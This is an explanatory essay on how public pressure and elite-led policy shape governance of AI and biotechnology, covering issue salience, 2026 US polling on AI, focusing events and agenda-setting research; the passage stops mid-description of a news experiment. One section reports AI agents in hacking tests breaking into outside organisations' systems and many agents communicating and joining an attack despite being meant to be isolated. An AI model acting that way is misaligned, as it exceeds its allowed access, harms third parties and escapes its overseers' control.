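# Public pressure and elite-led policy as routes to governing AI and biotechnology

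## Two routes to governing a technology

Governing a technology means limiting what people may do with it, through laws, guidelines or conditions on funding. Governments have set these limits in very different ways. In February 1975, about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how to resume gene-splicing experiments they had voluntarily halted. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts that the day after they finished, a new committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a federal agency that funds medical research, adopted their statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. In Europe, campaigners against genetically modified crops appealed to the public instead. In June 1999, with voters alarmed, the European Union's environment ministers stopped approving new products until stricter rules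 were in place. *Crisis of Democratic Governance and Centrifugal Forces in the EU* (Tiberghien and Papic, 2006) describes this step as meant to calm public opinion.

The European freeze is an example of the *public route*, or "outside game" as activists call it, in which voters, movements and open debate drive policy change. Asilomar is an example of the *elite-led route*, or "inside game", in which officials, experts, companies and lobbyists arrange policy change among themselves with little public involvement. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, people who worry about the dangers of AI have mostly played the inside game by taking jobs in AI companies, governments and think tanks, though some have recently turned to protests and hunger strikes.

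Few cases follow only one route. Town meetings, bills in Congress and attempts to stop the research in court followed Asilomar. In Europe, the ministers who responded to the campaign still relied on officials in Brussels to draft the new rules. The British campaign against the slave trade, which one AI activist cited to Transformer as a model, combined lobbying inside Parliament with popular support outside it, and took twenty years from the founding of its committee in 1787 to the Act of 1807. The useful question about a case is therefore usually which route came first and how much of the result depended on it.

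### What people think and how much they care

Pressure from voters depends on their positions on an issue and on its salience. An *issue position* is what a person thinks about a question when asked, for example whether the government should regulate AI. *Salience* is how much the issue matters to people compared with other issues, whatever their position on it. In a December 2025 survey by Navigator Research, a polling organisation, 60% of Americans said they wanted more regulation of AI, yet few ranked AI as a top issue. Even an answer that sounds intense may express only a position. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll in which nearly eight in ten registered voters called AI regulation extremely or very urgent, but the same voters could have called many other issues urgent too.

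Salience is limited because people's attention is limited. Voters who begin to care more about one issue may care less about others, even when nothing has improved on those issues (Good Authority, 2024). Pollsters usually measure salience by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country. *On the Salience of Political Issues* (Wlezien, 2003) argues that this question is flawed because it combines an issue's importance with the extent to which it is a problem. Wlezien defines importance as the weight a person gives the issue when judging politicians, and the extent of the problem as the distance between what the person wants and what the person gets. In the survey, people name the issue for which weight multiplied by distance is largest.

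A hypothetical voter gives housing a weight of 0.3 and AI a weight of 0.1. The distance between what she wants and what she gets is 3 on housing and 5 on AI. Multiplying weight by distance gives housing a score of 0.9 and AI a score of 0.5, so she names housing. If rents then fall and the housing distance shrinks to 1, housing scores 0.3 and she names AI, although she cares about AI as much as before and nothing about AI has changed. A rise in the number of people who name an issue can therefore mean that they care more about it, that things have got worse, or that some other worry has gone away. Wlezien found the second effect in American data for 1973 to 2000, with people naming the economy more often when it weakened.

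In the study of politics, an agenda is a list of the issues getting the most attention. The press has a *media agenda*, citizens have a *public agenda*, and the government has a *policy agenda*. *Agenda-setting* is influence over which issues get onto one of these lists. It differs from persuasion because a newspaper may keep its readers thinking about AI for a month without changing anyone's view of whether to regulate it.

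### The chain from claim to enforcement

The public route works only if several steps happen in order. Someone claims that a technology is dangerous, or an event makes the danger visible. Journalists cover it, and the issue becomes more important to the public. Politicians then see something to gain by acting, or to lose by not acting. They pass a law, and an agency enforces it.

Each step can fail independently. Journalists may ignore the claim. They may also cover it because their audience is already interested, in which case salience came before coverage; Good Authority calls this a chicken-and-egg question. Even when salience is high, a particular politician may have no reason to act. Parties gain most from issues on which voters consider them more competent, and neither American party has that advantage on AI yet (Navigator Research found that 23% trusted the Democrats to handle it and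 25% trusted the Republicans). A small group that cares intensely can still stop a popular bill, which is how Good Authority explains the failure of gun control in the United States despite majority support in polls.

Campaigners easily forget about enforcement once they have won the vote. The European Union adopted a stricter directive on releasing genetically modified organisms in April 2001. Many member states did not write it into national law until 2005, and France had still not done so when Tiberghien and Papic finished their paper in May 2006.

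The risk of failure compounds over the five steps from claim to enforcement. As a hypothetical example, if each step independently succeeded 80% of the time, all five would succeed about a third of the time.

In the elite-led route, an expert persuades an official who already has the authority to act, and neither needs media coverage or public salience. At Asilomar the official body was a funder, so it could attach conditions to its support without waiting for Congress. However, the interim rules covered only federally supported laboratories. To bind everyone else, a government generally needs a legislature, which gives voters influence again.

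### Kingdon's three streams

In 1984 the American political scientist John Kingdon published a description of policymaking that has room for both routes. He described three separate streams flowing through politics at the same time, rather than a sequence in which a government notices a problem, looks for solutions and then picks one. The *problem stream* consists of all the conditions competing for officials' attention. In the *policy stream*, specialists draft, criticise and redraft proposals, often long before anyone in power asks for them. The *politics stream* consists of elections, changes of government, pressure from interest groups and the "national mood". Kingdon used "national mood" to mean that many people in the country are thinking along common lines, and Hudson, in *National Mood*, adds that polls alone do not capture it.

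Major change becomes possible when the three streams meet: officials are paying attention to a problem, a workable solution exists, and the people in office have the motive and opportunity to adopt it. Kingdon called this brief moment a *window*. During a window, people he called *policy entrepreneurs* try to tie their favoured solution to whatever problem has just caught attention. Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, stress how little control these people have, and Kingdon himself compared them to surfers waiting for a big wave.

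Attention can jump to a new problem in days, while a workable proposal takes far longer to develop. Most windows of opportunity therefore close before anyone uses them, as Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out, so solutions may have to be ready before the attention comes. A campaign that is better at raising alarm than at drafting law may create an opportunity for somebody else's proposal, including one that the campaigners dislike.

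Later scholars split the window in two. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews this work, including a model by Herweg and colleagues in which an "agenda window" produces a proposal and a "decision window" determines whether it becomes law. Vetoes and party numbers matter most in the decision window. Howlett and colleagues, whom Signé also reviews, observe that participation is broad while an issue is getting onto the agenda, narrows to the formal authorities for the decision, and widens again when officials carry out the policy. On that view, a case can belong to the public route in its first year, when voters get the subject onto the agenda, and to the elite-led route in its second, when a few dozen people write the text.

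Kingdon's scheme is more useful as a vocabulary than as a testable theory. He built it from American health and transport policy, and its metaphors are loose enough to fit nearly any case after the fact. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited the framework, but only 334 claimed in their abstracts to apply it. They also repeat an earlier complaint that researchers share its terms without sharing definitions. A historian who writes that "the streams converged" in 1999 has described the outcome without showing that public opinion contributed to it.

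### Why long-term risks are hard for the public route

Political scientists call a sudden, visible event that draws attention to a problem a *focusing event*. A bridge collapse, for example, has a date, victims and an owner. The harm that people fear from an engineered organism or a future AI system may have none of these, which makes it harder for public pressure to build. Thomas Birkland, whose work Signé summarises, found that focusing events do not automatically create an opportunity for policy change. Much depends on whether the causes and harms are clear, whether the public was already interested, and whether organised groups are ready to use the moment.

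A further difficulty with future harms follows from Wlezien's algebra. He suspects that people more often have a problem with outcomes than with policies. If a catastrophe has not happened, there is no gap between the outcome people want and the one they have, so they may consider the subject important and still never name it to a pollster.

Politicians also seem less likely to take up technical questions from the public. Daniel Schiff compared attention to AI on social media with attention to it among members of Congress. According to Signé's summary, public attention to AI in general led policymakers' attention, but when Schiff separated the subjects, this was true only of AI's economic side and not of its ethical implications. This suggests that politicians choose which public concerns to respond to. However, the study measured public attention only on social media, and that attention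 could have risen first without causing politicians' attention to rise.

Regulation imposes immediate costs on firms that know they will bear them, while its benefits, if they come, are spread thinly over everybody, including people not yet born. This gives firms a strong reason to organise, and AI companies and their investors have done so. Transformer reports that Leading the Future, a network of political funds, started with more than $100 million to back candidates who favour the industry and oppose those who do not. Large technology companies also fund research and offer their own platforms as the solution to policy problems, so in Kingdon's terms they work in all three streams at once.

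Public pressure can still work for such risks, as it did with genetically modified crops in Europe. The feared harms were uncertain, distant and technical, and the seed companies were well organised, but the product was food, so shoppers could act on their doubts by not buying it. According to an account on the website of the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy (IATP), an activist network was already in place when the European Union let in modified soybeans in April 1996, and it went on to stir up consumers and put pressure on food manufacturers and retailers. Campaigners on other technologies have to find an issue that the public can act on as easily, and it may not be the risk that worries them most.

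Under the elite-led route, a few dozen specialists can discuss an improbable, technical harm without waiting for public concern. But this route does not reduce the influence of organised firms, which often know the officials better than the worried experts do.

### Three tests for the historical record

Public discussion of a technology and government action on it often increase together, but this alone does not show that one led to the other. A claim that public discussion caused the action should pass three tests, and so should a claim that experts caused it.

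The order of events is the easiest of the three tests to check but the least conclusive. If officials committed themselves to a policy before the press and the public took notice, the case that public pressure produced it is weak. But the dates are rarely clear-cut. An activist network may exist for years before a poll registers any concern, and a minister's speech can produce the coverage that later looks like public pressure. Officials also act on the anger they expect, so the prospect of an outcry can shape a policy that precedes it.

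The evidence for whether decision-makers acted on public feeling is what they said and wrote at the time, above all in private, where they had less reason to flatter voters. Public statements are harder to interpret. According to a reply from the European Union's side in Times Higher Education, five member states had blocked approvals of modified crops since October 1998, and had always cited the psychology of the consumer and living in a democracy. This is direct testimony that public feeling entered the decision, but a government would also want to give these reasons publicly if its real motive were to protect its farmers.

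*Would the action have happened anyway?* Nobody can observe the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened without the campaign, article or event in question. Historians approximate it by comparing places that had the same technology but different publicity, or by looking for drafts that officials had prepared before the public became concerned. The European freeze shows how hard the question can be to answer. By 1999 several countries had imposed their own bans, which were breaking up the common market and gave ministers a reason to want new rules whether or not they feared voters. But Tiberghien and Papic describe public concern as already high while those bans spread, so without that concern the bans might not have happened either. A campaign may also hasten or tighten a law that was coming anyway, in which case public pressure explains the law's timing or strictness but not its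 existence.

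## How a technology risk becomes a public issue

The public route begins when many people start to care about a risk at about the same time. Pollsters measure this in several ways, and their results on AI for the American midterm elections of November 2026 differed widely. Infobae's *¿Qué tan popular es la IA entre los votantes?* (2026) describes a New York Times/Siena University poll in which under 1% of voters called AI or data centres (the large computing sites that AI runs on) the most important issue in deciding their vote. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that AI ranked 10th of 11 issues in a Gallup poll, but that in exit polls 55% of voters in Ohio, 57% in Texas and 53% in Mississippi called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

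In polls, most Ohio voters said they weighed AI in their decision, while almost nobody in the country put it first. The pollsters asked about different things, so a campaigner can truthfully cite the first result and an industry lobbyist the second.

### What each question measures

New issues have the most difficulty showing up in surveys that ask voters to name the single most important issue. Each voter gives one answer, so someone who cares a great deal about AI but slightly more about rent is counted only under rent. If every voter rated the importance of the economy at 9 out of 10 and AI at 8, none would name AI, even though they all considered it very important.

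The question also produces very small counts. Nate Cohn, who analyses polls for the New York Times, explains in El País' *La influencia de la IA en las elecciones de Estados Unidos* that "under 1%" meant 11 people out of more than 1,500. Even if this were a simple random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 1.3%. If the share then doubled, the next poll might not detect it. The question is therefore good evidence that few votes depended on AI alone, but it is a poor way to tell whether concern was growing.

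Whether a technology registers as a public issue in a poll can depend on whether the pollster supplies a list of issues. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 196 Politics July Survey* (2026) asked American adults which one issue they would most like congressional candidates to talk about. Of the half who answered in their own words, 2% named technology or AI, 27% named something economic and another 27% had no answer. The other half chose from five issues that did not include AI, and 47% chose the economy. They could also write in an issue, but AI does not appear among the write-in answers that Pew reported. An open question shows what people already have in mind, while a list prompts them and can hide issues the pollster left out.

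Few voters choose AI as the country's biggest issue, even when a poll lists it among the options. When a poll for the news outlet Puck offered voters 16 issues, 2% picked AI as the biggest and 4% picked it first or second (*July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline*, 2026).

Other pollsters let people rate each issue separately, so respondents don't have to choose between them. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, putting it 11th of 16 issues. The percentages for all 16 add up to 823, so the average voter called about eight issues very important. AI's 44% was slightly below the average of 51% per issue.

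An issue's rank in a poll depends on which other issues the poll includes. In Gallup's poll, AI ranked ahead of only climate change, and in Pew's it also ranked just ahead of environment and climate policy, by 44% to 41%. AI looks stronger in Pew's ranking partly because Pew asked about several subjects that fewer voters care about, such as policies on gay, lesbian and transgender people.

The exit-poll question is the easiest test for an issue to pass, because a voter can call any number of issues a major factor. It also combined AI with data centres, so a voter angry about a nearby building site counted the same as one who fears human extinction. The Cato Institute reports that AI came last in several NBC exit polls, behind issues such as the cost of living and corruption. The majorities in Ohio, Texas and Mississippi are best read as an upper limit on how many voters gave AI some weight.

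In the New York Times/Siena poll, only 82% of voters had an opinion about which party would handle AI and data centres better, compared with 97% for immigration. Cohn infers that many voters have not yet worked out what they or the parties think about the subject.

### Whether salience has risen

Although AI ranked low in 2026, some measures show it climbing. Blue Rose Research, a firm that tests how far campaign messages help Democrats, placed AI 29th of 39 issues in its slides *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*, but reported that AI had gained more importance over the preceding year than any other issue. An issue near the bottom of a list has more room to climb. Navigator Research recorded an increase from 7% to 21% in the share of Americans who count AI among the top issues. The share who made AI their first choice in Puck's polling hardly changed. It was 1% in *April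 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), compared with 2% in July, and rounding could account for the difference.

These results are compatible if more people have begun to include AI among several concerns while very few have moved it to the top.

One reading of the polls is that AI became more salient to the public while people's positions on it barely changed. Reuters/Ipsos polling supports this. About 62% of Americans feared in October 2026 that AI could get out of control, roughly the same share as in August 2025, despite a year of incidents and warnings. Demand for regulation was also high before most of those incidents became public. In February and March 2026, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*.

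Over a longer period, people did become more worried about AI. A Fox News poll in December 2025 found that 63% of registered voters were extremely or very worried about it, up seven points from two years earlier. Among voters under 30, the increase was 13 points. Some of this increase may reflect rising salience, because being "very worried" expresses how much a person cares about an issue as well as their position on it.

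Comparing answers to different questions can't show whether opinion has changed, because wording affects the answers more than any trend so far. Blue Rose Research found that 18% of people were optimistic and 39% pessimistic about AI's long-term impact on society as a whole, but 44% were optimistic and 41% pessimistic about its "future development", a 26-point difference in optimism. Judged by repeated questions, the claim that positions barely moved is about right for the fear of losing control between August 2025 and October 2026, but too strong for worry about AI since 2023.

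Candidates gave AI more attention than the polls on voters' first-choice issue suggested. The Washington Post examined the websites of 1,200 candidates for Congress and governor and found that AI or data centres were an issue in nearly 40% of races, as World Journal's *美國人對AI焦慮 兩黨候選人相關政見超以色列、種族主義* reports. In April, only 6% of senior congressional staff had expected the subject to be among voters' three most important issues, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026).

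One explanation is that campaigns learn things about voters that national polls do not cover. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, told the Post that late in 2025 he began to notice focus group participants complaining about AI or data centres without being prompted, and others joining in with sharper criticism. A candidate who hears this repeatedly may reasonably add a page on AI to the campaign website, even if almost none of the participants would name AI as the country's biggest problem.

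### Focusing events

A sudden event can raise salience much faster than this. Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defines a focusing event as one that is sudden, fairly rare, and either does harm or suggests that greater harm is possible. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at almost the same time.

A school shooting meets all of these conditions. In June 2022, after a gunman attacked an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas, 55% of registered voters told Gallup that gun policy was extremely important to their vote. By October the figure was 38%, according to The Hill's *Economy, abortion, crime top voters’ concerns before midterms*. War can have a larger effect. In March 2026, the war in Iran displaced the economy as the most important issue on an open-ended question to voters, according to Napolitan News Service's *In Their Own Words*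 (2026). The news service found that 24% named Iran, war or foreign policy in May, and 15% did so in June.

AI also had sudden events in 2026. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages when they should have been isolated from one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. On 30 July, Anthropic, another AI developer, disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests that its staff had misconfigured.

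These incidents fit only part of Birkland's description. They were novel and suggested that worse could follow, but the victims were organisations, and few voters lost anything. The news also came out in stages, so there was no single day on which the whole country learned that something had gone wrong. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, and the detailed reports came out on 26 August. Anthropic's breaches dated back as far as April.

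The polls show no jump like the ones that followed Uvalde or the start of the war. In Pew's open question, which closed on 12 July, before anyone had disclosed the Hugging Face attack, 2% named technology or AI. The New York Times and Siena interviewed voters from 8 to 13 September, after both companies' disclosures, and still found under 1%. The polls asked different questions, so the small drop between them isn't meaningful, but either would have shown an increase of ten or twenty points.

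September's poll may have been too early to reflect that month's warnings from AI researchers and executives. Cohn writes that concern about AI safety became a major political subject in the ten days after the pollsters had settled their questionnaire, which did not ask about safety. The Cato Institute dates the "under 1%" result to October, which would place it after the warnings, but the October survey was a separate poll. In the October survey, 22% called the economy the country's most important problem, 11% inflation and 10% immigration, according to Financial Express' *Democrats gain ground ahead of midterms*.

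Gallup's low ranking is therefore the best evidence from after the warnings. Gallup interviewed 1,057 registered voters between 1 and 19 October, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*. By then, the incidents and the warnings had both been in the news for weeks.

The incidents may have affected which dangers people associate with AI. In an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 65% saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs and 33% a high risk of human extinction. Hacking may have ranked above job losses because the agents had just done it, but it is also a familiar crime that people feared long before AI. Without spring results for the same question, it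 is unclear whether the figure rose.

### Data centres, electricity bills and jobs

People notice when their bills go up, even if they do not follow the news. Petrol is the clearest example from 2026. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of Americans very concerned about petrol prices rose from 34% to 56% between January and July, a period in which the United States went to war with Iran. No measure of concern about AI has changed that quickly. In the July survey, 54% were very concerned about the price of electricity and 49% about the role of AI in the economy.

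Data centres connect those two worries because they use a great deal of electricity. Broadband Breakfast's *Voters' Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025), an Associated Press report, describes an example in Georgia. The state's main utility raised monthly bills six times in two years, to about $175 for a typical household, and then proposed spending $15 billion on new generating capacity, mostly for data centres. A candidate for the state's utility commission campaigned against the increases and won. Analysts quoted in the report also attribute higher bills to the cost of modernising the grid and protecting it from storms and wildfires, so data centres probably get more blame than their share of the bill justifies. People's beliefs about the cause affect the issue's salience more than the actual breakdown of costs does.

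In the September New York Times/Siena poll, 61% of voters opposed building data centres for AI in the United States, as did nearly 80% of those under 30. Pew asked voters what they think of political leaders who support building data centres nearby, and 61% said they disliked this in a leader (43% "a lot" and 18% "a little"). This question is about how voters judge politicians, so it comes closer to Wlezien's sense of importance than a question about whether AI is important. The result suggests that data centres could lose a politician votes even where AI in general would not.

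People who oppose data centres mostly object to their effects on the environment and local communities, rather than to AI itself. When pollsters asked opponents for their main reason, 32% mentioned water or the environment, 21% the effect on local communities and resources, and 18% a general distrust or dislike of AI, according to TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US*. Campaigners who worry about losing control of AI therefore have allies in these disputes, but most of those allies have other priorities. More than half of the opponents would accept limits on construction in place of a ban, and a limit on water use would not reduce the risk of an AI agent escaping its test.

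People have so far had less direct experience of AI's effect on jobs. In the Annenberg survey, 41% of working Americans were somewhat or very worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours to AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that more workers expected AI to make their work easier than harder, even though they tended to think it would reduce the number of jobs overall. Many people therefore fear job losses that haven't happened yet and may affect somebody else.

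The wording of poll questions can also inflate reported concern about job loss. Blue Rose Research found that 56% of people were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job in the next year *because of AI*, but only 52% were concerned that this would happen *for any reason*. Anyone concerned about losing a job to AI should also be concerned about losing one for any reason, so the first figure should not be higher than the second. Mentioning AI seems to have prompted some people to report a worry they would not otherwise have mentioned.

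### Downs's attention cycle

Concern that rises may not last. Anthony Downs, an American economist, argued in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) that public attention to many domestic problems passes through five stages:

1. In the *pre-problem* stage conditions may already be bad and specialists alarmed, but the public has not noticed.
2. Dramatic events bring *alarmed discovery*, together with enthusiasm about solving the problem quickly.
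3. People then realise what a solution would *cost*, in money and in sacrifices by large groups.
4. Interest *declines*. Some people become discouraged, others find the subject threatening or boring, and a newer problem starts to attract attention.
5. In the *post-problem* stage the issue receives only occasional bursts of interest, although the agencies and programmes created at the peak may continue.

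Downs expected this course for problems that hurt only a minority of people, result from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and are not exciting enough to hold an audience for long. Losing control of AI has the first two features. Hardly anyone has suffered from it, and 67% of Americans in the Annenberg survey had used AI at least a few times in the past month. It is doubtful that it has the third, since stories about machines escaping their makers have held audiences for generations.

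The speed of decline in other cases partly supports the theory. Gun policy lost 17 points in about four months after Uvalde, although Congress had not solved the problem of school shootings. An issue can also lose public attention without improving because another issue replaces it. In October 2025, 24% of Americans told Gallup that the economy was the country's most important problem, down from 43% a year earlier. Inflation had just risen to 3%, according to The Daily Beast's *CNN’s Data Guru Stunned by Americans’ Shift on the Economy*, but a government shutdown was dominating the headlines, and 28% named the government or poor leadership.

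Downs thought that concern about the environment would fade more slowly than concern about most issues, because pollution was visible, threatened nearly everyone, and could be blamed on a small number of companies. Data centres and electricity bills have similar features, so there is reason to expect AI to keep some public attention even if there are no further break-ins. That attention might be modest, as it is for the environment. More than fifty years after Downs wrote, 41% of voters told Pew that environment and climate policy was very important to their vote. Cohn compares AI with climate change, which small groups care about passionately but which has little influence on national election results.

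The cycle is hard to refute because Downs gave no timetable, so almost any rise followed by a fall will fit, and a new event can always restart it. It does make the testable prediction that if no new incidents occur and bills stop rising, the share of Americans who count AI among the top issues should fall. Infobae reports that some strategists in both parties instead expect the issue to grow as the technology advances, with AI perhaps becoming the central issue of the 2028 presidential election. Unlike the problems Downs had in mind, AI has capabilities that keep changing, and each change can bring new experiences and accidents.

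### Why the pandemic did not make biosecurity a voting issue

Biosecurity, which means preventing the accidental or deliberate release of dangerous pathogens, is a useful comparison with AI because it has had a much larger focusing event, the COVID-19 pandemic. In April 2020, 45% of Americans told Gallup that the coronavirus was the country's most important problem, far higher than the share that has ever named AI.

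Six years later the subject had almost disappeared from election polling. Pew and Puck each listed 16 midterm issues, and neither list included pandemics, engineered pathogens or laboratory safety. Pew's open question in July 2026 had no category for these subjects either, though it had categories for answers as rare as 1%. That result matters because a closed list can miss real concern, as Pew's did with AI. A few of the 4% who said healthcare may have had pandemics in mind, as may a few whose answers Pew grouped as "other".

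Belief in a laboratory accident seems to have spread while the salience of the COVID-19 pandemic collapsed. In *Nearly Three-in-Ten Americans Believe COVID-19 Was Made in a Lab* (2020), Pew found that 23% thought someone had developed the virus intentionally in a laboratory and 6% thought a laboratory had made it accidentally. By early 2023, about two-thirds told the Economist and YouGov that the virus had definitely or probably leaked from a laboratory in China. The true change is smaller than the gap between these figures, because a virus can leak from a laboratory without having been made there. With AI, fear of losing control stayed level while salience rose. What people believe about a risk can evidently change separately from how much they care about it.

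The fall in attention needs no special explanation, since attention to guns and to the war in Iran fell too. It is harder to explain why the pandemic left so little lasting concern about preventing the next one. Wlezien's account of "most important problem" answers offers one reason, which is that these answers reflect the gap between what people want and what they have. In 2020 people wanted the pandemic to end. Vaccines and immunity closed most of that gap by making the disease less dangerous, and the next outbreak had not yet created a new one.

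Direct experience also led people to argue about how governments had responded to the pandemic rather than about laboratory research. Hundreds of millions of Americans lived through closed schools, mask rules and vaccine requirements, while very few had any contact with a virology laboratory. The virus's uncertain origin also made it harder to settle on a rule to prevent another pandemic, since the remedy would be to regulate the wildlife trade if the virus came from an animal market, but to regulate research if it came from a laboratory. Scientists and intelligence agencies were still divided years later, so the pandemic lacked the clear cause that, according to Birkland, helps an event change policy.

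These explanations are inferences from the timing and from what happened with other issues, because pollsters rarely repeated the same question about laboratory safety often enough to test them. Given the 2026 polls, the most persuasive explanation is that nothing kept reminding people of the risk. A monthly electricity bill reminds people of a nearby data centre, but people living near a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses have no such reminder until something goes wrong.

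## What journalists can and cannot put on the agenda

Few people have direct experience of an engineered virus or an AI agent that escapes its test environment, so most of what they know about either comes from the news. Researchers have long asked whether journalists can make people care about problems they have not experienced. The best evidence concerns familiar subjects such as crime and national defence, rather than AI or biotechnology.

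### Chapel Hill, 1968

Research on agenda-setting began in the university town of Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential election. For *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, McCombs and Shaw (1972) interviewed 100 registered voters who had not yet committed to a candidate, because they expected these voters to be the most open to campaign news. They asked them what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over almost the same weeks, they recorded the political coverage in the nine sources that supplied nearly all the town's political news: five newspapers, two magazines and two television networks.

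They then compared how much coverage each main issue received with how often voters named it. The correlation was 0.967 for prominent stories and 0.979 for minor ones, where 1 means that coverage and voter mentions rise together in a straight line.

These figures compare two short lists of issues. They do not show that the voters who saw the most news about crime worried about it most. They also do not show whether editors shaped voters' concerns or printed what they knew their readers cared about. Both groups may also have been reacting to the same events, such as the Vietnam War and that year's riots in American cities.

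McCombs and Shaw acknowledged that the correlations did not prove their hypothesis. They thought it unlikely that the voters had shaped the coverage, since none of the nine news sources was based in Chapel Hill and five were national. But if people in Chapel Hill had much the same worries as readers elsewhere, editors could have been responding to those shared worries.

The study weakened one rival explanation, that voters adopted their own party's priorities. In 18 of 24 comparisons, the concerns of voters who leaned towards a candidate matched the news as a whole more closely than news about their own side.

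### Edited news broadcasts

An experiment can settle the direction of influence by changing only the news. For *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, $20 each to watch the evening news at Yale University on four consecutive days. The viewers believed they were seeing recordings of the previous evening's broadcast, but the researchers had inserted old stories about a chosen problem and removed other stories.

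In the first experiment, some viewers saw 18 minutes of stories about weaknesses in American defences over the four days. They ranked defence sixth among eight national problems before the broadcasts and second afterwards. Its rank did not change among viewers who saw no such stories. In a second experiment, pollution rose from fifth to second among viewers who saw stories about it. Stories about inflation had no measurable effect, probably because viewers had already rated its importance at an average of 18.5 out of 20.

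Viewers of the altered news also gave the problems it stressed more weight when judging the president's overall performance, an effect the researchers call *priming*. This is close to what Wlezien means by importance, and it is the effect a campaigner would most want from news coverage.

Only 13 people saw the defence stories in the first experiment, and the researchers questioned them just one day after the last broadcast. At home, those viewers could have changed the channel or missed the news.

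### A coin toss for publication dates

King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, ran the experiment outside the laboratory. They spent nearly five years persuading 48 mostly small news outlets to work with them. Thirty-three, including The Nation and Ms. Magazine, took part in the final experiments, and the others helped with trial runs.

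Each experiment began with one of 11 broad policy areas, such as immigration, jobs or climate. Two to five outlets volunteered to work as a "pack" and agreed on a narrower subject within that area. Each prepared about one article: an investigation, a feature or an opinion piece. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected no major news in the policy area, and tossed a coin to decide which week the pack would publish. In the other week, the outlets tried not to publish more than usual on the subject. The researchers then compared the total number of Twitter posts about the whole policy area on six days of each week.

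Because the week was chosen by coin toss, editors' sense of what readers already wanted cannot explain why people talked more in one week than in the other. McCombs and Shaw could not rule out that explanation. Surprise events were also equally likely to fall in either week.

King and colleagues ran 35 of these experiments between October 2014 and March 2016. On average, the outlets published about three more articles in the policy area in the publication week than in the comparison week. Posts about the area rose by 19.4% on the first day, and 3,287 more people took part in the discussion. The effect shrank to about zero by the sixth day. Over the week, people wrote 13,166 additional posts. The increase was similar among Democrats and Republicans, men and women, and people in different regions.

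### Why discussion did not rise by 62%

The researchers reported the week's extra posts as 62.7% of one day's volume, which implies that people normally wrote about 21,000 posts a day in each policy area. Press accounts often omitted that the baseline was a single day. Harvard Gazette's *Small media, big payback* reported that discussion rose by more than 62%, although King explains later in the article that he means 62% of the first day's volume, spread over the week.

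The increase is much smaller as a share of the whole week's discussion, at about 9% (62.7% divided by seven). King and colleagues give 10.4% because they counted posts on only six days. So three small outlets, with about three articles between them, raised a week's national discussion of a subject by roughly a tenth, which is still a large effect for so little coverage.

This average is uncertain, and results varied widely between experiments. The researchers roughly estimate that a confidence interval would run from about zero to twice the reported effect, with values near the middle more likely. In the median experiment, discussion on the first day was only about 5% higher in the publication week than in the comparison week. Results ranged from about 70% lower in the least successful experiment to about ten times as high in the most successful. Leaving out any one outlet's experiments hardly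 changed the average. A campaigner who places a few articles can expect a small effect, though a large one is possible.

It is also unclear how three articles produced so many posts. The researchers recorded 26,720 extra page views, or about two for every extra post, which seems low because most readers don't post about what they read. Only about 570 of the extra posts were about the articles' specific subject. Some of the rest probably came from people responding to other people's posts, since 90 of 200 posts the researchers checked by hand were retweets. The page-view count was also too low, because some outlets did not supply data and the statistical model underestimated the increase.

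The experiments may understate the influence of larger outlets. King and colleagues also looked at unexpected stories in the New York Times. After one about fracking and drinking water, discussion of water quality rose by more than 300% for a day. The researchers did not randomise these stories, and they selected days with little competing news, so this evidence is much weaker than the main result.

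None of the 11 policy areas was specifically AI or biotechnology. All 11 were subjects that many people already argued about, and a new subject may have fewer people ready to join in. The study also counted posts and did not include a survey of which issues mattered most to people. A burst of discussion that ends within six days would probably not show up in a poll a month later unless journalists kept returning to the subject.

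### What a single story changes

*Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) tested whether news stories also change what their readers know and want. It reports four experiments at Focus Online, a German news site that reaches about 45% of the country's adult internet users each month. The experiments ran between December 2022 and October 2023, each with between 3,251 and 4,296 readers.

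Readers who agreed to take part saw what looked like the site's usual front page but was a copy in which the researchers had placed either a true story or a false one. For example, some read that crime had fallen for the fifth year in a row, and others that it had risen for the fifth year in a row. The story appeared either as ordinary news or as sponsored content, which outsiders pay to publish, from TruthExpress.de, a site the researchers had invented. As soon as a reader tried to click or scroll, the page closed and three questions appeared, about the fact, a related attitude and a related policy. Afterwards, the researchers told readers what they had altered.

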